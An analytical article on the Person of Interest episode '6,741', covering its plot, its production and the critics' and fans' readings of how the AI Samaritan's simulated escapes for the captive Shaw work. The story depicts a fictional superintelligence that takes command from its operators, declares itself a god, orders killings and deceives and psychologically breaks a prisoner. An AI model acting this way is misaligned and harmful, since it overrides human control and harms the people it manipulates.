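# "6,741": Samaritan's Simulated Escapes of Shaw in Person of Interest

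## The series, the two superintelligences and the story of the episode

"6,741" is the fourth episode of the fifth and last season of *Person of Interest*, an American science-fiction crime drama that ran on CBS from September 2011 to June 2016. Lucas O'Connor and Denise Thé wrote the episode, Chris Fisher directed it, and CBS first showed it on 16 May 2016. Its main character is Sameen Shaw, a former government assassin held prisoner by people who serve Samaritan. Samaritan is a hostile artificial superintelligence (ASI), an artificial mind far more capable than any human. For nearly all of the episode's 43 minutes, Shaw appears to escape, find her friends in New York and strike back at her captors. The last scene reveals that she has never left the operating table. Her captors simulated the escape in her brain, and she took it for real. It was the 6,741st simulation they had run on her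 to find out whether she would lead them to her friends and to the rival superintelligence her friends protect.

### The Machine and Samaritan

That rival is the Machine, and the series is mostly about what its builder and his friends do with it. In the story, American agencies gained the right to read e-mail and monitor phone calls after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they had no good way of sorting what they collected. Harold Finch and Nathan Ingram built the Machine to do this and sold it to the government for a dollar. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Machine*, the system combines camera footage, phone calls, location data, payments and e-mail, and predicts violent acts from them. It outputs only a Social Security number, the nine-digit number the American government uses to identify a person. Whoever receives the number has to work out whether that person is about to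 commit a crime or be the victim of one.

The Machine sorts its predictions into two lists. "Relevant" numbers concern national security, and the government acts on them. "Irrelevant" numbers concern ordinary planned violence, such as a murder within a family, and Finch had programmed the Machine to delete that list every midnight. Ingram thought this abhorrent and secretly built a back door to the list. After Ingram's death, Finch began using the back door, and the Machine now passes him the irrelevant numbers by payphone, coded as library book titles. Smithsonian Magazine's *How TV's "Person of Interest" Helps Us Understand the Surveillance Society* describes the basic plot of the series as Finch and an ex-CIA agent, John Reese, chasing these numbers to prevent the crimes.

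Finch is afraid of the Machine he created. He built it so that people could alter it only through physical access to its hardware. For years he also had it erase its memory each night, because letting it outgrow its code was an "existential risk humanity cannot afford".

Another programmer, Arthur Claypool, built Samaritan in the same period to meet the same government demand, but without these limits. Person of Interest Wiki's page on Samaritan infers that the government would have preferred it, since officials wanted an open system that they could point at individuals. Officials soon lost control of it. Decima Technologies, a private intelligence company under John Greer, brought Samaritan online at the end of the third season and won it access to the government's surveillance feeds. According to the plot summary in *Person of Interest*, a rewatch thread on the website MetaFilter, Samaritan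 asks Greer for his commands, and Greer answers that Samaritan is the one who gives commands and asks what they are.

From then on Samaritan directs human servants, who kill people it judges to be threats. When the two systems confer through human speakers in the fourth season, Samaritan reveals that it regards itself as a god and, in Gizmodo's summary, sees humanity as greedy, corrupt and in need of a firm hand. The Machine also guides people, but Finch has taught it not to treat lives as expendable, and it generally lets the people it advises decide for themselves.

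The Machine's side is small. Finch (Michael Emerson) is a reclusive billionaire programmer who funds the team and provides most of its moral restraint. Reese (Jim Caviezel), a former Army Special Forces soldier and CIA officer, does much of the fighting. Root (Amy Acker), born Samantha Groves, is a hacker and killer who once kidnapped Finch, hoping to "set free" the Machine, and has since become its closest human go-between. Lionel Fusco (Kevin Chapman) is a New York police detective who helps with the numbers but does not yet know that either superintelligence exists. Shaw (Sarah Shahi) is a physician who left medicine for the military and then killed people for the government, working from the Machine's relevant numbers, whose source she knew only as "Research". She is blunt and violent, and claims to feel very little.

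On the other side, Greer (John Nolan) is an elderly Englishman who believes Samaritan should rule, and Jeremy Lambert (Julian Ovenden) is the smooth younger operative who often speaks for it.

### How Shaw was lost, and why

Shaw's captivity begins with "If-Then-Else", a fourth-season episode that CBS aired on 6 January 2015. Samaritan has attacked the New York stock exchange and is wrecking the financial system. Finch, Root, Reese and Fusco go into the building to undo the damage, and Decima's gunmen trap them there. The Machine compares plans by simulating their outcomes, and the best plan it finds gives them only a slim chance of getting out alive.

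Shaw, who has been on a subway train dealing with a man in a bomb vest, arrives with explosives and improves the team's chances. They reach the elevator, but it won't move unless somebody presses an override button on the far side of the hallway. Shaw kisses Root to distract her, steps out, shuts the gate on her friends and presses the button. Martine Rousseau, one of Samaritan's killers, shoots her several times as the elevator doors close. The audience last sees Shaw's face in front of Martine's gun before the screen goes black with a bang.

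Bryant reports in *Person of Interest Bosses, Star on Shocking Exit and That Big Kiss* that the writers devised the storyline after Shahi told the producers she was expecting twins. Jonathan Nolan, who created the series, said they had no choice, since nobody could write a pregnancy into the part of a woman who travels the world killing people. TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Talk Shaw's Exit/Possible Return, 'Pissed-Off' Root* (2015) adds that the producers already meant to kill off a major character that season, so the pregnancy seems mainly to have determined which character it would be. They left themselves room to bring her back. Nolan said they had spent half an hour at the sound mix making the final bang impossible to identify, and he was dismayed to hear that the closed captions had labelled it a gunshot.

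Two episodes later, the audience learns that Shaw is alive when "M.I.A.", the thirteenth episode of the season, ends with Greer talking to her as she lies in a hospital bed. Her friends don't know this. Near the end of the season, Root gets into the building that holds Shaw, finds her coat in an empty room and sees Samaritan's people putting her into a car outside. According to the Person of Interest Wiki, Samaritan's operatives then overpower Root and bring in Finch as well.

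To save Finch and Root, the Machine reveals that it is hiding in the American power grid. Samaritan drives it out, and the two escape with only its core code, compressed to fit into a briefcase. At the start of the fifth season they rebuild it on 300 PlayStation 3 consoles in a disused part of the New York subway. Samaritan does not know where that is, so a captured member of the team is very valuable to it.

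In August 2015, Give Me My Remote's *PERSON OF INTEREST* carried the first firm news of Shahi's return, when co-showrunner Greg Plageman said that she should be back by the fifth episode, and she was. CBS showed "6,741" fourth, although the crew had made it seventh. O'Connor had revealed the title in October 2015 without explaining it. TV Insider's *Shaw and Root Reunite on ‘Person of Interest’ (PHOTO)* printed CBS's advance description, which stated as fact that Shaw escapes her captors and that the team is unsure of her mental state. Kevin Chapman is credited but does not appear in the episode.

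An estimated 5.31 million American viewers watched "6,741" on the night it aired, 28 per cent fewer than the 7.34 million who had watched the previous episode. Most of the drop was probably due to the day of the week. CBS was airing two or more episodes a week, and in these first weeks the Monday broadcasts, including "6,741", drew between five and six million people, while the Tuesday ones drew about seven million. Recordings played back within a week brought the episode's total to 7.69 million. "If-Then-Else" had drawn about ten million in its first broadcast, when the series was still a regular midseason fixture. Viewers seem to have thought highly of "6,741", as IMDb's *6,741* lists a score of 9.3 out of 10 from some 5,300 votes.

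### The escape

The episode opens with a surgeon fitting an electronic chip ("the implant") between Shaw's ear and her brain stem while Greer looks on. According to Eclipse Magazine, Greer remarks that it is much more complex than the chip a colleague once had put into his dog. Shaw has been a captive for nine months, and Lambert mentions that she has killed six men in that time.

Shaw's captors want to convert her. No full transcript of the episode seems to be available, but TV Tropes' *Recap / Person Of Interest S 05 E 04* quotes many of its lines, including the offer Shaw hears at this point. Her captors can show her "the face of a god" if she asks, or they can wipe her slate clean, and she is told, "The choice is yours."

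Shaw chooses neither. She stages a tantrum and comes away with a shard of broken mirror. Lambert has been questioning her about people from her past, asking "Dead or alive?" about each one, and she has promised to make him bleed as soon as she is free of her straps. She cuts the straps with the shard, uses a nurse as a shield when Lambert fires at her, and shoots him. She then forces him to swallow a large dose of a sedative, wondering aloud whether he will come through it "dead or alive". He is still alive when she uses him, in a wheelchair, as a shield against the guards, before leaving him behind.

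Outside she discovers that the hospital is on an island. A fast boat happens to be moored offshore, and she takes it.

In New York, Shaw has a taxi drive in circles for hours until she is sure nobody is following. Her mother is from Iran, and she chats with the driver in Farsi. She then goes into a pharmacy to cut the implant out of her head. Partway through, she has the first of several blackouts and loses awareness of what she is doing. When she comes back to herself, her hands are covered in blood and the implant is apparently still in place.

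Shaw has no way of calling her friends, so she arranges for the Machine to do it. The Machine gives warning of planned murders, so she ties up the shop assistant and threatens to kill him. "Looks like your number's up," she tells him. She also wipes her blood off on his shirt, and Church (2016), in *Person of Interest Season 5 Episode 4 Review*, picks out her treatment of the terrified man as the funniest part of the episode. Samaritan also watches for such threats, and its operatives arrive first. Shaw holds them off until she runs out of bullets, and Root kills the last of them.

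### Reunion, and the first doubts

Root and Reese take Shaw, the team's only qualified doctor, to a subway car and remove her implant with a knife while the train is moving.

Afterwards they bring her to Root's loft, where she sees Finch again, and Bear, the team's dog. Shaw soon accuses Finch of not having looked for her hard enough, and he admits that he had assumed she was dead. He will not let her near the Machine until he knows that Samaritan has neither turned her nor put a tracker on her. But Root tells her, "I never stopped looking for you," a line quoted in Doux Reviews' *Person of Interest* (2016).

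When the others have gone, Root offers to comfort Shaw, who turns her down. A little later Shaw changes her mind, and they have sex for the first time, damaging some of the furniture. Root asks about the scars on Shaw's body. Shaw says they date from her old job, and that what Samaritan's people did to her was mostly psychological. Her training had taught agents to send their minds to a safe place under torture, and Root asks where she went. "Nowhere," Shaw answers. "The training was bull." She does not tell Root that her blackouts have continued even though the implant is out.

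Reese has meanwhile had the implant examined. He meets Root at a diner and tells her that it is a placebo that could not have controlled anyone. He asks what else Samaritan might have done to Shaw, since something is plainly wrong with her. Shaw, who has heard everything through a listening device she planted on Root, walks in. She says she expects suspicion from Reese, but she tells Root, "I can't believe that you can't trust me".

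Shaw responds to their doubts by proposing to attack Samaritan that same day. She reasons that Greer must have a way to shut Samaritan down, and that he would trust nobody else to carry it. She deliberately reveals her location over a phone, and Samaritan sends two operatives to fetch her. Reese and Root overpower them, trace a call to Greer and capture him. In the scuffle, Shaw knocks Greer's gun aside, and the shot wounds Root.

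### The church, the deaths and the reveal

On Finch's instructions they take Greer to a church, which Finch, with some irony, considers the one place to hide from a machine that thinks it is a god. Greer calmly tells them that his life does not matter to Samaritan. Shaw complains to him about her nine months strapped to a table and begins torturing him. She finds a USB drive under the skin of his arm. Finch examines it and concludes that it holds a kill switch, a program that would shut Samaritan down. He needs a networked computer to use it, so he and Root leave to find one. Reese and Shaw stay with Greer, and Reese later goes out to check the surroundings.

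Alone with Shaw, Greer tells her that his people let her escape, and that they broke her months ago without needing an implant. He says he let the team capture him, and that the drive is a trap that will expose the team's position once Finch plugs it in. He adds that using a drive was her idea. Shaw has another blackout, during which she shoots him in the head.

She and Reese set out to warn Finch. On the way it happens again. When Reese turns his back, she shoots him. She urges him to stay down because Samaritan's operatives are watching from the end of the alley, and he dies there.

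Root finds Shaw at an abandoned playground. Shaw confesses that she has killed Reese, and she is about to kill Root too. Root tries to talk her out of it. Shaw then takes back what she said in the loft. She did have a place she went to when they were torturing her, and it was with Root: "You were my safe place." She shoots herself, and Root holds her body as Samaritan's operatives close in.

The scene changes to the operating room from the beginning of the episode, where Shaw lies alive and Greer stands by unhurt. A doctor gives Greer the result: "Good news, she waited an extra hour before she shot you."

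"How uplifting," says Greer.

Everything since the opening has taken place in Shaw's head. SpoilerTV (2016) counts only a few seconds at the start and end as real. Reese is alive somewhere in New York, and neither he nor Root knows where Shaw is. The simulation that just ended was number 6,741, and Greer tells the doctors to begin number 6,742.

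## How Samaritan tests Shaw, and why the test keeps failing

Greer's people want Shaw to reveal the Machine's location and to kill for Samaritan. According to TV Tropes, they let her "escape" repeatedly, hoping she will either lead them to the Machine or turn on her friends. The episode never explains how the simulation works. It shows one complete run, a doctor's one-line report on it, and Greer's order to start again. Viewers have inferred the rest, with some disagreement.

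### Who makes the false world

At least some of what Shaw experiences must come from her captors. Early on she hears that her friends have compressed the Machine to its core code. SpoilerTV points out that this happened at the end of the fourth season, when Shaw had been a prisoner for months, so she can only know it because Samaritan's side told her. But her decisions must be her own, or there would be nothing to test. Whether the rest comes from Shaw or her captors is disputed, and most of the dispute is about Root.

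*And how will I remember you?* (2016), an essay on the blog cathyleaves, offers two possible explanations of where the simulated Root comes from. In the one it favours, Shaw's memories and imagination supply the simulated world, and Samaritan adds prompts to steer it. Root is then largely Shaw's wish, a gentle and chivalrous woman with a luxurious apartment and a jacket to lend. In the other, Samaritan builds Root by itself from what it thinks Shaw wants and will respond to, and Shaw plays along because even a copy reminds her that the real Root is out there. Autostraddle's *Root and Shaw's "Person of Interest" Reunion Is One of The Best* goes further than the first explanation and treats the simulated Root as Shaw's own invention, including the pet names and Root's promises that she never stopped searching for Shaw.

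The oddities that viewers noticed help to decide between these, though some help less than they seem to. *One tough firecracker* (2016), a blog review with the best list of clues, objects to Root's apartment because the real Root now lives in the subway station with the Machine and has no loft "out in the sticks". But Root settled in the station after Shaw's capture, and neither Shaw nor Samaritan knows where she sleeps, so either would have had to make up a home for her.

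The missing subway station is more useful evidence of where the simulation's setting comes from. The team was using it as a hideout before Shaw was lost, so she could give it away, but nobody in the simulation mentions it. SpoilerTV's explanation is that Samaritan doesn't know about the station and Shaw's mind refuses to reveal it. Keeping that secret would be harder if her mind also supplied the setting, because the station ought to appear as soon as someone proposed going back to base, and she would have to keep it out of her imagination thousands of times. If Samaritan supplies the setting, the station is missing because Samaritan has never seen it, and Shaw only has to avoid going there or talking about it. However, *And how will I remember you?* finds a possible trace of the station in the subway train where her friends cut out the implant, as if Shaw were using real scenery in an unrecognisable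 form.

SpoilerTV and TV Tropes explain Fusco's absence in the same way: Samaritan has no idea that he works with the team. This is doubtful. TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap* (2015) lists him with Finch, Reese and Root among those whom Samaritan's gunmen trapped under the stock exchange, and he got as far as the elevator with them. Doux Reviews asked at the time whether Lambert and Martine had seen him there. Samaritan would have to have overlooked a New York police detective in the company of three people it was hunting. A simpler explanation is that he is no use to the test. Fusco doesn't know that the Machine exists, so a simulated Fusco could hardly help Shaw lead anyone to it. (Bear the dog doesn't know either, but he does appear, to the alarm of *One tough firecracker*.)

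Finch's remark about Arthur Claypool, the programmer who built Samaritan, is the best evidence that somebody other than Shaw is writing the dialogue. Finch explains to Shaw who Claypool was, as though he were merely a former colleague, even though she had worked on Claypool's case with Finch. A Finch drawn from her memory should have known that, while an outsider imitating him might easily get it wrong. But the remark may simply be exposition, since television characters often tell each other things they both know for the benefit of the audience.

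Reese and Finch are also less fully drawn than usual. *One tough firecracker* finds that Finch uses fewer long words than he normally does and that Reese is barely present, and Flickering Myth found Reese too calm about the danger to Finch. This may be because Samaritan understands them poorly or because Shaw is preoccupied with Root.

A few scenes fit neither account well, because Shaw could not have witnessed them. Greer and Lambert talk behind a window while she is on the operating table, and again when she is supposedly under sedation. If the whole simulation is happening in her brain, nobody experiences these conversations. Perhaps Samaritan keeps its characters running when Shaw isn't looking. More likely the writers wanted to tell the audience about the implant, though *One tough firecracker* would have left the scenes out. Elsewhere the episode shows only what Shaw could have perceived.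 She turns out to have been listening to Reese and Root at the diner, and both Reese's fight outside the church and Finch's search for a computer happen off screen.

Everything in the simulation also goes remarkably smoothly. A fast boat is waiting, Lambert is easily defeated, and luring two agents to a diner is enough to find Greer. This could be Shaw's wishful thinking, but Samaritan has a practical reason to arrange it, because a run in which she never gets off the island would reveal nothing about her friends.

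Samaritan probably creates most of the simulated world. The main evidence that Shaw imagines it herself is how well Root suits her, but Samaritan would be aiming for that and has 6,740 earlier attempts to learn from. Shaw's feelings may still influence the Root she meets. Either way, the confession that Root was her safe place comes from Shaw herself.

Some clues are only for the audience. IMDb notes that the usual opening monologue is missing and that the title sequence has no music. Telltale TV's *Person of Interest Review* (2016) mentions strange transitions and camera angles that slightly disorient the viewer. Eclipse Magazine mentions indistinct figures in the background shadows, apparently watching.

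### The implant and the kill switch

The implant is a placebo, and Greer says that his people broke Shaw without it. *One tough firecracker* complains that this makes it pointless, but Uproxx's *Shaw and Root reunite on a powerful 'Person of Interest'* explains its effect on viewers. Everything about the escape feels wrong, which ought to make them suspect a simulation. But the implant gives them an equally plausible theory, that Greer has reprogrammed Shaw and let her go, and viewers who think they have spotted that twist stop looking for another.

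The implant should have much the same effect on Shaw. She has blackouts and her friends behave oddly, but a chip in her head explains the blackouts, so she doesn't need to doubt the world around her. It also gives her an urgent reason to find her friends, because she has tried and failed to remove it alone.

Reese's discovery that the implant does nothing pushes Shaw further. Her friends now have no explanation for her behaviour except that she has changed. She wants to prove them wrong, and the quickest way is to hand them Greer. Greer is carrying the drive, which needs a networked computer, so Finch has to go somewhere to plug it in. Each step follows from Shaw's character and brings the simulated team closer to exposing itself.

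The drive's purpose is less obvious. TVLine's *Person Of Interest Recap* (2016) calls the supposed kill switch a beacon. A beacon would work in reality, but a simulation has no real signal to trace, and the simulated Finch can't know where the real Finch would go. The drive can only help if Shaw reveals the location, by telling Finch where to take it, going there herself, or picturing the place in a way the doctors can read from her brain. She does none of these and stays behind with Greer.

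Greer's taunt that the drive was Shaw's idea makes sense because she had expected him to be carrying a kill switch and found one under his skin. Either the simulation gives her what she expects to find, or she drew the same conclusion in earlier runs and Samaritan wrote it into later ones. Greer could also be lying, since he is part of the simulation and says whatever might move her.

Samaritan seems to be using one simulation for two conflicting purposes, finding the Machine and turning Shaw into a killer. To find the Machine, Greer should keep quiet about the trap until Finch has plugged in the drive. Strangely, he instead tells Shaw that she is broken and will murder all her friends. That seems better suited to making her a killer, and she soon shoots Greer and Reese. But it also prompts her to set out to warn Finch and, in the end, to shoot herself.

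### The extra hour

The doctor reports as good news that Shaw waited an extra hour before she shot Greer. Mark (2017), in *Mark Watches ‘Person of Interest’*, enjoys how Samaritan's people measure progress by how long they survive rather than by how close they get to the Machine.

The hour is a poor measure. A longer run gives Shaw more chances to let something slip, so delay might be useful, but she could wait a week before shooting Greer and still not go near the subway station. The hour is a slightly better measure of conversion, since a Shaw who put up with Greer for longer each time might eventually not shoot him at all. Even so, she ended this run by killing herself to save Root, which suggests she had not been converted.

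It's also unclear what the extra hour is measured against. Telltale TV takes it as the total gain from nine months' work. The doctor could equally mean an hour more than last time or than the previous best, and a single comparison can't show whether Shaw is weakening or just varies from run to run.

Telltale TV also says that Shaw follows the same path in every run and always ends it with her own suicide, and several other reviewers assume this. The episode supports only part of this account. The doctor's remark implies that she has shot Greer before, but it doesn't indicate how the earlier runs ended. Mark imagines more variety, with some runs over in seconds and others in which Shaw leads Greer's team down dead ends for fun.

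### What Shaw remembers

After each failure the doctors start again from the operating table. TV Tropes says that Shaw won't remember her reunion with Root in the next run, and *One tough firecracker* likewise describes her as living through each run from scratch. Mark suspects that she knows what is going on, because she talks about a safe place in the mind and then keeps returning to Root. Her behaviour in this run suggests that she forgets, because she is dismayed to find herself on an island, which she would expect if she remembered the earlier runs.

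The test depends on Shaw forgetting the earlier runs. If she knew the city was simulated, she could shoot anyone she liked, and Samaritan would learn little about what she would do in the real one. But if she forgot everything, she would start each run exactly as she started the first and be no closer to breaking at number 6,741. The extra hour could then come only from changes to the script or from chance. Samaritan can wear her down only if something carries over between runs, and later episodes show that a good deal did, but whatever carries over may also teach her that she is in a simulation.

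### One run an hour

Shaw complains to Greer that she has spent nine months strapped to a table. Fitting 6,741 simulations into nine months would take about 25 a day, or one every 58 minutes without a break. If she gets eight hours a day for sleep, meals and Lambert's interrogations, the average simulation can last at most about 38 minutes.

Shaw experiences much more than 58 minutes in the simulation. The taxi drives in circles for hours, and several more hours pass in the loft before she changes her mind about Root. If the 58-minute run covers a full day, time in the simulation passes about 25 times as fast as it does for the doctors. The extra hour before she shot Greer would then have taken about two and a half minutes in the operating room.

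Or Shaw may not live through every moment of a simulation. It could skip the dull parts and leave her with the impression that they happened, as dreams do. SpoilerTV noticed an odd jump from Shaw refusing Root to Shaw in bed with her. This looks like ordinary television editing, but such a jump would also shorten a simulation. The 58 minutes is only an average, so if many runs ended in seconds, as Mark supposes, others could have lasted for hours.

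The nine-month figure is uncertain because Shaw gives it inside the simulation, where Samaritan controls what she knows about the date. Shahi gave a similar figure before the episode aired, telling TVLine that her character had been missing for "9, 10 months, however long". Ten months would mean a run every 64 minutes. The doctors may also have started late, since Shaw arrived with several bullet wounds, and they would then have had to run the simulations more often. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of one run an hour.

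TV Tropes mentions that, before the reveal, a viewer might have guessed that 6,741 was the number of hours Shaw had been in captivity. That would have been a good guess, since 6,741 hours is about 281 days, or a little over nine months. This is also within a day of the conventional length of a pregnancy. IMDb describes the nine months as a nod to Shahi's own pregnancy, although the match with the episode's title may be a coincidence.

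### The Machine's simulations in "If-Then-Else"

Jonathan Nolan told the entertainment site IGN that "6,741" was a thematic companion piece to "If-Then-Else", the episode in which Shaw was lost. The earlier episode showed the Machine's simulations, and this one showed "Samaritan's take on that". A week after "If-Then-Else" aired, he had joked in io9's *Forget Skynet* that the Machine could make a whole "simulation show" in which Shaw could come back to life.

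The Machine runs simulations to choose a plan. With Finch, Root, Reese and Fusco trapped under the stock exchange, it looks for the way to complete their mission that inflicts "the minimum amount of damage on the team members", as The A.V. Club's review of "If-Then-Else" (2015) puts it. Doux Reviews lists the three options the audience sees. In option 336,742, Finch and Root go to the server room while Reese and Fusco secure the way out, and Finch dies. Option 506,738 swaps the pairs, and Reese and Root die. Option 833,333 keeps all four together. In the first two, Shaw kills the man with the bomb vest on her subway train. In the third, she takes Fusco's advice and talks the man out of using the bomb.

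The Machine has almost no time left, so it chooses option 833,333 even though it gives the team only a 2.07 per cent chance of survival. That chance falls to about 1.3 per cent after Reese and Root are hit, then rises to 22.48 per cent when Shaw arrives with explosives. Doux Reviews reads the last on-screen figure as 20.53 per cent.

To save time, the Machine also simplifies the people. In one run it replaces their dialogue with descriptions of it, so Reese says "Coolly delivered sadistic warning" and Root answers Fusco with a "Funny yet insightful retort". Its models of them are good but not perfect. The Machine correctly predicts that Fusco will be confused about who Root is talking to, but it has him call her "Nutter Butter", when the real Fusco says "Banana Nut Crunch".

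Flashbacks to 2003 show where the method came from. Finch plays chess with the Machine in a park, and it learns to look ahead through possible moves and narrow them down. Once it wins regularly, he tells it that he doesn't enjoy the game, which comes from a brutal age when people believed that some lives were worth more than others. He says that real people are not pieces, and that anyone who sees the world as a game of chess "deserves to lose". According to Doux Reviews, the Machine applies this lesson in the stock exchange, where a machine that ranked lives would have sacrificed Fusco, the easiest team member to replace.

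The Machine runs its simulations internally. In one of them it kills a simulated Finch so that the real Finch, who feels nothing, doesn't have to die. It then gives his friends a plan that they are free to depart from, as Shaw does when she steps out of the elevator. Samaritan instead simulates the world around the real Shaw to find the point at which she gives way. She feels everything that happens to her there, including the bullet.

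This also explains why Samaritan is so slow. The Machine gets through its options in seconds because it has models of everyone involved. Samaritan evidently can't model Shaw well enough to predict what she will do, and it couldn't calculate the location of a hideout that only she can reveal. It therefore has to run each simulation in Shaw's own brain, about once an hour.

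## What the simulations do to Shaw, and whether the twist is a cheat

The simulations continue in "A More Perfect Union", which CBS aired on 23 May 2016, a week after "6,741". In simulation 7,054, Greer tries persuasion. He takes Shaw out to watch Samaritan's operatives prevent a war between the United States and Russia, and argues that the Machine would have noticed the danger too late. Shaw is unmoved and asks, "That's, what, 7,053 times you've tried to get me to murder my friends?" Telltale TV's reviewer, who had been suspicious of "6,741" from early on, took longer to recognize this simulation and was certain only when Samaritan blew up New York.

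If Shaw's figure is right, the doctors have run 312 more simulations since the one in "6,741", about 13 days' work at one an hour. More importantly, she knows the figure. She could not have kept count herself if she forgot every run, as TV Tropes assumes, but her captors may have told her. Either way, she now knows that she has been through thousands of simulations, which ruins the original test.

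Greer's change of tactics makes sense in this light, because a good argument might win Shaw over even if she suspects she is in a simulation. But the averted war he offers as evidence is worthless if he staged it. According to Telltale TV, Greer rightly appeals to Shaw's wish to protect people but forgets that she also wants to protect her friends.

### The doctor and the radio message

In "QSO", shown the next night, Lambert takes Shaw for a walk through the hospital. This time the hospital is real, but she can't tell, and she is so fed up with simulations that she refuses whatever he offers her. Her captors then trick her into killing a real doctor while she believes she is in another simulation.

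This is a second way of making Shaw a traitor. Her captors leave her in the real world and let her think it is a simulation, where killing somebody has no consequences, whereas the first way was to pass off a simulation as real. *And how will I remember you?* argues that Samaritan has been working to make Shaw so confused that she does its bidding in reality while believing that none of it counts.

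Samaritan probably did not plan the second method from the start. The placebo implant in "6,741" helped keep Shaw from doubting her surroundings, but the second method works only if she doubts them. More likely, Samaritan found a use for the damage the first method had done, since every failed simulation gave her another reason to disbelieve what she saw next.

The second method is also limited, because it might get Shaw to kill for Samaritan but is much less likely to get her to reveal the Machine's location. She has good reason to keep that secret even when she is sure she is in a simulation, since the doctors watching it are real. She also wouldn't necessarily kill her friends just because she believed she was in a simulation. *And how will I remember you?* claims that she doesn't kill Root in any of the simulations, even after realising what they are, because she would lose her sense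 of herself. The episodes show too few runs to establish this, and she does shoot Reese in "6,741". But if the claim is true, Root is safe from Shaw in the real world too, even if Shaw believes it is a simulation.

Shaw is the person in most danger. She has learned to end simulations by killing herself, and in "QSO" she is about to do it for real, with a needle to the eye, when she hears a radio message from Root.

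Root has spent the episode in New York, working as a producer on a conspiracy theorist's radio show, where the Machine sent her after she demanded its help finding Shaw. Samaritan has been hiding coded orders in the show's interference noise, and its operatives pick them up at every facility it runs. Anything Root adds to the noise will therefore reach the building where Shaw is, even though Root doesn't know its location. She uses an electromagnetic field meter to send a few characters of code, which are "4A" according to Telltale TV and "4AF" according to *And how will I remember you?* The longer version seems likelier, because the message refers to Shaw's remark that she and Root together would be like a four-alarm fire in an oil refinery.

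The message persuades Shaw that Root is really out there. *And how will I remember you?* considers it too private for Samaritan to have invented. That argument is reasonable if Samaritan writes the simulations from the outside and has never heard the joke. It is much weaker if Shaw's own memories help supply the simulated world, because a simulated Root could then know everything Shaw remembers her knowing. Shaw might also have repeated the joke to one of several thousand simulated Roots while the doctors listened. The message is therefore decent evidence but not proof, though it is enough to make her put off dying. Her captors subdue her again, and she begins to plan an escape.

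Root, meanwhile, almost gives Samaritan the Machine's location, which all those simulations failed to get from Shaw. Root knows where the Machine is, and she offers to surrender to Samaritan's operatives if they will take her to Shaw. Reese arrives before they can make the deal.

### Johannesburg

Shaw escapes in "Reassortment", which CBS showed immediately after "QSO". She sedates her nurse, goes through the walls of the hospital and comes out in the prison next door. She discovers only then that she is in Johannesburg. The city is hundreds of kilometres from the sea, so the island and speedboat of "6,741" were invented.

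An inmate helps Shaw out of the prison. Lambert confronts her and taunts her by saying she is still in a simulation. She kills him and drives away in his vehicle.

Lambert presumably tells Shaw she is in a simulation so that she will see no point in escaping and give up. But it is a strange thing to tell someone who has every reason to want him dead. If he is telling the truth, killing him does no harm, and if he is lying, he is keeping her captive. Shaw can decide to kill him without knowing which is true, whereas with the doctor she did need to know and guessed wrong.

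As Shaw drives, the radio reports on a near-outbreak of a virus in New York, which the audience has just watched Finch's team contain. The report mostly assures viewers that the scene is real. Telltale TV's reviewer called it concrete proof, but added "I hope". Shaw still can't be sure, because she didn't see the outbreak and knows that a simulation could include a radio report.

The producers intended Shaw to remain unsure. In TVLine's *Person Of Interest Bosses Preview Finch's Big Turn, Episode 100's Action Sequence*, published before the next episode, Greg Plageman confirmed that "she has finally escaped and it's real". But he said that Shaw was still going back and forth about it, and that her grasp on reality was now the pressing issue. Jonathan Nolan added that the biggest obstacle between her and her friends might be "the induced psychosis of being forced to kill herself 7,000 times".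 His round number also supports the reviewers who assumed that all or nearly all the simulations ended in her suicide.

### Root's answer

In "Sotto Voce", which aired on 30 May, Shaw is in Mexico. Two smugglers are forcing a family out of a truck in the desert because they think the family has paid too little. Shaw overpowers them, gives the family the keys and sets off on foot for the United States. She gains nothing by helping, and if she is in a simulation the family doesn't exist, so her choice suggests that Samaritan has not convinced her that nothing matters.

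Shaw is much less sure of herself around Root. When they meet in New York, Root is overjoyed, but Shaw is afraid of getting her killed. Shaw threatens to shoot herself, whether or not she is in a simulation.

Shaw considers this the cautious choice. She has no way to tell whether she is in a simulation, and this is the only act that seems to keep Root safe either way. In a simulation, her death would end the run before she could hurt Root or give anything away, as it did at the end of "6,741". In the real world, it would protect Root from whatever Samaritan has turned Shaw into.

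Root doesn't try to prove that she is real, and it's hard to see how she could. Instead she threatens to kill herself if Shaw does. Shaw's suicide would then protect the real Root only if this one is a simulation. Otherwise, Root would die too. Shaw backs down. By the end of the episode she is standing beside the East River with Root, Reese, Finch and Fusco, who has finally learned about the Machine.

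The others have reason to be wary of her. In an interview with Give Me My Remote, published the next day, Michael Emerson compared Shaw to a relative who was presumed dead and turns up "not quite right". Jim Caviezel said that Reese, who knows about interrogation, fears she could be a "Manchurian candidate", someone whose captors have programmed them to act on the captors' behalf without knowing it. "It might not be her choice," he said. Emerson expected the subject to come between Root and everybody else.

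There was hardly time for that. In "The Day the World Went Away", shown on 31 May, Samaritan discovers Finch's identity, and Shaw worries that her return has led it to him. In fact, Finch gave himself away by revisiting a café where he had once taken his fiancée. Later, during a gunfight, Root tells Shaw that the real world is essentially a simulation anyway. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Day the World Went Away*, she adds that even if the two of them are "just noise in the system", they "might as well be a symphony".

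Root is flirting, but the remark is also a reply to Lambert, who had told Shaw she was in a simulation to make her stop trying. Root grants that they might be in one, but thinks what they do matters just as much. If Shaw accepts this, the second method of turning her no longer works, because she would have no reason to behave worse in a world she thought was simulated.

Root dies later in the same episode. She drives Finch away while Shaw stays behind to hold off their pursuers, and she swerves to take a sniper's bullet meant for Finch.

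### Is the twist a cheat?

Critics loved "6,741". Matt Fowler of IGN gave it ten out of ten and called it a masterpiece, The A.V. Club's review, *Once again, a character’s long-awaited return inspires a standout episode*, gave it an A, and SpoilerTV put it among the three best episodes of the series. Yet nearly all of them felt obliged to explain why they didn't mind the ending, because a story that turns out not to have happened is one of the most disliked devices in television.

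Mark, who makes the complaint most fully, wants writers to commit to what they create and calls it lazy to hit a "reset button" that lets them explore a shocking event and then cancel it. Doux Reviews usually resents such episodes as a wasted hour, and Uproxx calls "it was all a dream" potentially one of the laziest devices. Chancellor Agard of Entertainment Weekly finds most of these episodes gimmicky. The A.V. Club adds that they can feel manipulative, since the writers can see how far a character will go without dealing with the consequences.

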